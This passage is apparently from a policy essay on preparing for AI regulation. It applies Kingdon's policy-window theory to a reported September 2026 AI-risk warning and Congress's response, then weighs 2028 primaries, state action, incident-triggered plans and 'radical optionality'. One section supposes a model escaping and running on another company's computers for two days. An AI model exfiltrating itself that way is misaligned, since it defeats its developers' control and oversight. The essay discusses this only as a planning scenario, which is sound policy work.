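These are extrapolations, and even the starting point is uncertain. METR said in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the best models of December may already be further along. A model that fails half the time is also of little use where mistakes have serious consequences. An eightyfold increase in task length does not make models eighty times as dangerous, because the danger depends on what the tasks are and who is trying to stop them. Progress could also slow, for instance if the companies that called for a slowdown in September carry it out.

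Even at the slower rate, many memos would become outdated. Suppose this memo recommends that developers notify the government before releasing any model that can do a full week's work unaided. In December 2026, that might sound like a rule for rare future systems. Starting from 16 hours, the best models would pass 40 hours by late May 2027 at the faster rate and late September at the slower one, before anyone votes in a primary. By 2029, the rule might cover ordinary office software.

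An expert would do better to recommend that a named office set the threshold and revise it every six months. The memo can then concentrate on questions that change slowly and that an AI playbook would also have to cover, such as who can legally stop a model. A description of current models belongs on a separate dated page, which the expert can replace before each meeting. The plan should also make sense if progress slows, because an expert who predicted eightyfold growth and got twelvefold will look like an alarmist.

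An election can also change who reads a briefing. In September an expert might have written to Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. After the midterms, according to the National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*, his likely successor was Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.

### Kingdon's theory of policy windows

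The political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know why governments suddenly take up some subjects after ignoring them for years. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), he drew on 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy in the late 1970s. He concluded that policy depends on three largely independent processes, which he called streams.

In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. A worsening statistic, a disaster or complaints about an existing programme can cause this. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals and criticise each other's, often for years before any politician is interested. The proposals that survive are usually practical, affordable and compatible with what politicians value. The political stream consists of the national mood, pressure from organised groups, and changes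 in who holds office.

A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change gives advocates a chance to attach a ready proposal to a problem while politicians are receptive. Kingdon thought this usually takes a persistent person, whom he called a policy entrepreneur. Some windows are predictable, such as the start of a presidency, while others follow an unexpected disaster. Either kind can close quickly because attention moves elsewhere, officials feel they have done enough, or nobody has a workable proposal.

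### The September 2026 test

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, which he had joined in May. He wrote that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all" before 2030. By the next day the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). Within 24 hours, at least 22 elected leaders, mostly Democrats, had replied with calls for legislation.

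Lichtenberg noted in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) that other people had given similar warnings. Coxon's warning probably had more effect because the July attack on Hugging Face had given people an example to connect it with. He had also left Anthropic two months before his equity vested, so it was hard to accuse him of advertising the company's products, and colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with him. Rozen reported for Reuters that the reaction drew in lawmakers who seldom speak forcefully about AI.

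Congress now had both a problem it wanted to solve and proposals. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists the main federal bills, and The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* describes a California law on independent auditors. Many of the measures politicians promoted that month were older than Coxon's post.

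| Proposal | Origin | Written before 8 September? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act: outside audits, and power for the commerce secretary to restrict development if catastrophe is imminent | Introduced in July | Yes |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July | Yes |
| California's rules for AI auditors | Signed on 9 September | Yes |
| Senate safety bill from Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Revision of a 2023 bill | Partly, but without an agreed text |
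| Ban on superintelligence from Sanders and Casar | Announced on 3 September | At least in outline |
| Stop Rogue AI Act: federal guidelines for tracking AI agents | Announced on 9 September | Probably, since it responds to the Hugging Face attack |
| Newsom's order to speed up state AI law | Signed on 18 September | The law was, but the order was apparently new |
| Special session of Congress on AI | Requested on 9 September | Apparently improvised |

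Politicians mostly responded with improvised requests for meetings. Representative Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican, wanted the special session. Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee, an idea Representative Ted Lieu had also pitched privately to House Democratic leaders. Speaker Mike Johnson thought politicians and company heads should "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. Some substantive ideas also seem to have come quickly. In a video four days after Coxon's post, Representative Ro Khanna demanded a ban on AI that improves itself, according to the L.A. Times' *California lawmakers urge criminal penalties, emergency legislation to rein in unchecked AI* (2026). A bill would have to say how the ban applies to a programmer who uses AI to write code for the next model.

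The political conditions for action were missing. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the House had only four working days left before the election, and its leaders showed little urgency. Johnson refused to hold an emergency session, arguing that rushed rules would lose the race with China. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. On the left, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) suggested in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* that the AI companies' finances might be the real reason they wanted a slowdown, and that existing laws would be enough.

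The Senate bill shows how little time there was to act. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week. On 15 September, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, judged that the time to act before the midterms had essentially run out. By 29 September the talks had stopped, and Cruz said he and the Democrats still didn't agree on the text (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

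The governors could act faster, but only where they had a measure ready. In a speech on 17 September, Josh Shapiro asked for federal rules, independent oversight and more transparency. He had already signed an order on AI, but it governs how Pennsylvania's government uses generative AI, so it does little about a dangerous model that a company builds elsewhere. Gavin Newsom already had an AI safety law, and on 18 September he signed an order to bring its start forward. Both men said that states could not do the job alone, according to Boston 25 News.

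Kingdon's theory fits these weeks well. Alarm and ready proposals did not produce a federal law, because the people who controlled Congress and the White House did not want one. But the theory is flexible enough to fit almost any outcome. If the Senate bill had passed, an analyst could have said that Coxon had changed the national mood and opened the political stream. This makes the theory more useful for checking which conditions are missing than for predicting whether a bill will pass.

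The proposals outlasted the talks. After the midterms, Representative Lori Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte. Her version would add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build new models. The arrival of a new majority, a predictable change, gave the July bill a second chance, but it may also have made the bill harder to pass in the Senate, where Democrats will need Republican votes.

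### Are the 2028 primaries the decisive moment?

Some safety advocates think electing a president who understands AI risk should be a top priority. A president can do a lot without Congress, as Biden did when he used emergency powers to make developers report safety tests. The primaries are a good time to influence the choice, because candidates who agree on taxes and health care need other ways to stand out. Campaign promises can also affect what a candidate does later, because a candidate who promises to control AI has to hire someone to explain how, and that person may still be advising them if they become president.

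Barack Obama has given AI safety experts some help. He said in September that 2028 presidential candidates should have a "clear plan" for responding to concerns about AI, the L.A. Times reported.

Advocates who wait for the candidates to declare may start too late. In the March 2025 forum post *2028 Should Not Be AI Safety's First Foray Into Politics*, Richardson argued that the movement's first major political test should not be one it has to win. He listed things that ordinary campaigners know but safety advocates mostly didn't, such as who their supporters are, which messages work, and which issues voters trust them on. He doubted that anyone could learn these things by theorizing, and suggested trying real campaigns in the 2026 midterms or in other countries.

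Advocates did get that practice. Alex Bores's defeat in New York taught them that sponsoring a well-known AI safety law does not guarantee a seat in Congress, and in the autumn they learned that the issue of data centres can draw a crowd. Nobody has yet tested whether fear of losing control of AI moves many votes in a presidential primary. Richardson himself was not very confident that electoral work deserved priority over other AI safety work.

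One objection to concentrating on the primaries is that voters care more about other things. In August 2026, Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* assumed that AI was not a top issue for most voters, except where data centres affected their electricity bills. But in an exit poll three months later, cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress.

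The poll combined AI with data centres, so it weakens the objection but doesn't settle it. A voter who wanted to stop a noisy building near her home would have given the same answer as one who feared extinction. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres. At a September rally in New York, an audience cheered when the Democratic candidate Cait Conley promised to ban data centres, but nobody directly mentioned the wider risks of AI, Boston 25 News reported. Bores thinks people are "channeling all of their concerns" about AI into this fight. If he is right, a candidate could connect the local complaint to the larger danger, but if he is wrong, a candidate who changes the subject to rogue agents will lose the audience.

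Politicians may also stop listening. Experienced politicians have met many groups that each think their issue is the most important in the world. One senior House Democrat, who thought Coxon was wrong, told Solender that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually undermine their own credibility, but agreed that Congress needed to understand AI better. An expert could probably have gotten this lawmaker to listen by describing the July attack and offering to help staff understand it.

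The objection about timing is harder to answer. Coxon's warning was about the period up to 2030. If the most important choices come in 2027 or 2028, Trump, the new Congress and a few company heads will make them, and even a perfect promise from a future president will come too late. For an expert who thinks there is a one-in-three chance of this, the promise has two-thirds of the value it would otherwise have, which is a reason to spend some time elsewhere but not to give up on 2028. Someone who puts the chance at nine in ten should spend very little time on candidates who have no power now.

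Many likely candidates already have power. Newsom can sign executive orders until he leaves office, Shapiro runs a large state, and Mark Kelly and Jon Ossoff can write bills in the Senate. An expert can ask one of them for an immediate step that would be useful even if the politician never becomes president, and that would give the candidate an achievement to mention in a debate. Pete Buttigieg holds no office, so the value of briefing him depends much more on the election.

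### Four ways to prepare

Briefing current officials first makes the most sense for someone who expects important decisions soon. Congress will have new committee leaders in January 2027, and a House group, the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, is already asking for this kind of help. The caucus, chaired by two Democrats and a Republican, wants to help write AI bills. According to Lau and colleagues, its members also plan to ask their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what went wrong when an AI system malfunctions, and to advise Congress on a response.

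This approach can waste months if the expert teaches the wrong people. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, has not ruled out a select committee on AI, but several incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. An aide who learns the subject in the spring may find that another committee has taken it over by the summer. The senior Democrat who doubted Coxon wants a select committee partly so that it can "do that work for me".

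Election years also shorten the time available to pass laws. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reports that when a reporter asked Cantwell in June 2026 whether Congress could still pass an AI law that year, she replied, "It's June". If the same is true in 2028, the new Congress has about a year and a half. The president could also veto any bill that passes. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends making better arguments for safety, but these may not help with a president who has heard the warnings and called them a hoax. Experts who want early action will have to look for narrower measures that he could accept, or attach measures to spending or defence bills that he needs.

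Working through states avoids some of these obstacles. Democrats won full control of six more state governments in the midterms and will hold 30 governorships. State lawmakers have also begun to share what they learn. Bores started a group chat in 2025 to work out how to deal with AI lobbyists, and it had nine members from seven states by March 2026, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). An expert who helps one member fix a definition may see the correction appear in several bills.

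State work achieves little if the federal government overrides it. Trump's December 2025 order challenges state AI laws, and lawmakers from several states have warned Congress about a proposal to override state laws on model development before federal protections are in place (StateScoop's *Coalition of state lawmakers again urges Congress to reject AI preemption proposal*). In the National Law Review's view, the new majority makes such an override much less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to set a minimum. But the Associated Press reported in December that lawmakers still hadn't agreed. States also can't negotiate a treaty with China or control chip exports, so state work can't address dangers that require either.

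A third approach is to write plans that take effect when an incident occurs. Suppose a developer finds that one of its models has been running on another company's computers for two days. A useful plan would name the official to call first and include a letter telling the developer to stop the model and keep its records, with the legal basis for each demand. It would also include questions for a hearing the following week and a short bill for Congress to consider after that. Someone would be responsible for keeping the plan current, checking the phone numbers every few months and rewriting the technical parts as models change.

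The plan should also list what the incident would not prove. Advocates who have waited years for a crisis will be tempted to use the first one to argue for their favourite proposal. If a model escapes because a tester left a password in a file, that is a good reason for stricter security rules but a poor one for a global ban on research. Officials who feel that advocates have exploited their alarm may not consult them again.

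Event-triggered plans would have helped in September, when many politicians wanted to act within a day. The Hart-Rudman commission's design for a homeland security agency was used in a similar way after the attacks of 2001. But a plan is useless if nobody notices the event. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to the National Law Review. OpenAI reportedly took about a week to detect the July attack, so even with that rule, Congress could have learned of it about nine days after it happened. Event-triggered plans fail completely if people can't recover from the first serious incident.

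In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose an approach that doesn't wait for an incident. They write that instead of choosing whether to regulate AI, "governments can prepare to regulate". They assume that AI as important as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that nobody yet knows the best rules for it. They also assume that governments will eventually have to control it to some degree and need years to learn how. They conclude that governments should build up their staff, information and legal powers now, and decide later how strictly to regulate.

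Their measures include reports from AI developers, protection for employees who reveal dangers, secure ways for allied governments to share information, and stronger security against model theft. They also want definitions that officials can update faster than Congress can amend a law, which would solve the problem of the 40-hour threshold. Optimists who expect the government to discover that strict rules are unnecessary could support much of this list, as could pessimists who expect it to discover a danger in time.

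Winter and Bullock argue that their measures would cost taxpayers money but put only a negligible burden on companies. This is plausible for whistleblower protection but less so for government testing, because their list includes mandatory tests before release, and a company waiting for a result could lose customers to a rival. They are more persuasive on timing, because a government that starts hiring specialists only when the danger is obvious will probably not have them in place when it needs them.

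The approach fails if the government keeps preparing and never decides. Officials could collect incident reports for two years and still have no agreed point at which they would stop a model. Writing down in advance which findings would trigger stricter rules would help. The approach also offers little to people who think the danger is already clear, such as supporters of Sanders's ban, who will see a new testing office as permission for AI development to continue.

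An office with flexible powers can also weaken its definitions quickly, and a president could use its authority to punish a company he dislikes. Congress could reduce these risks by requiring the office to publish its reasons for each change and letting companies appeal quickly to a court. A new president could still leave the office without staff, as happened to the White House pandemic office, so an expert who gets it created in 2027 will need to brief the next administration about it in 2029.
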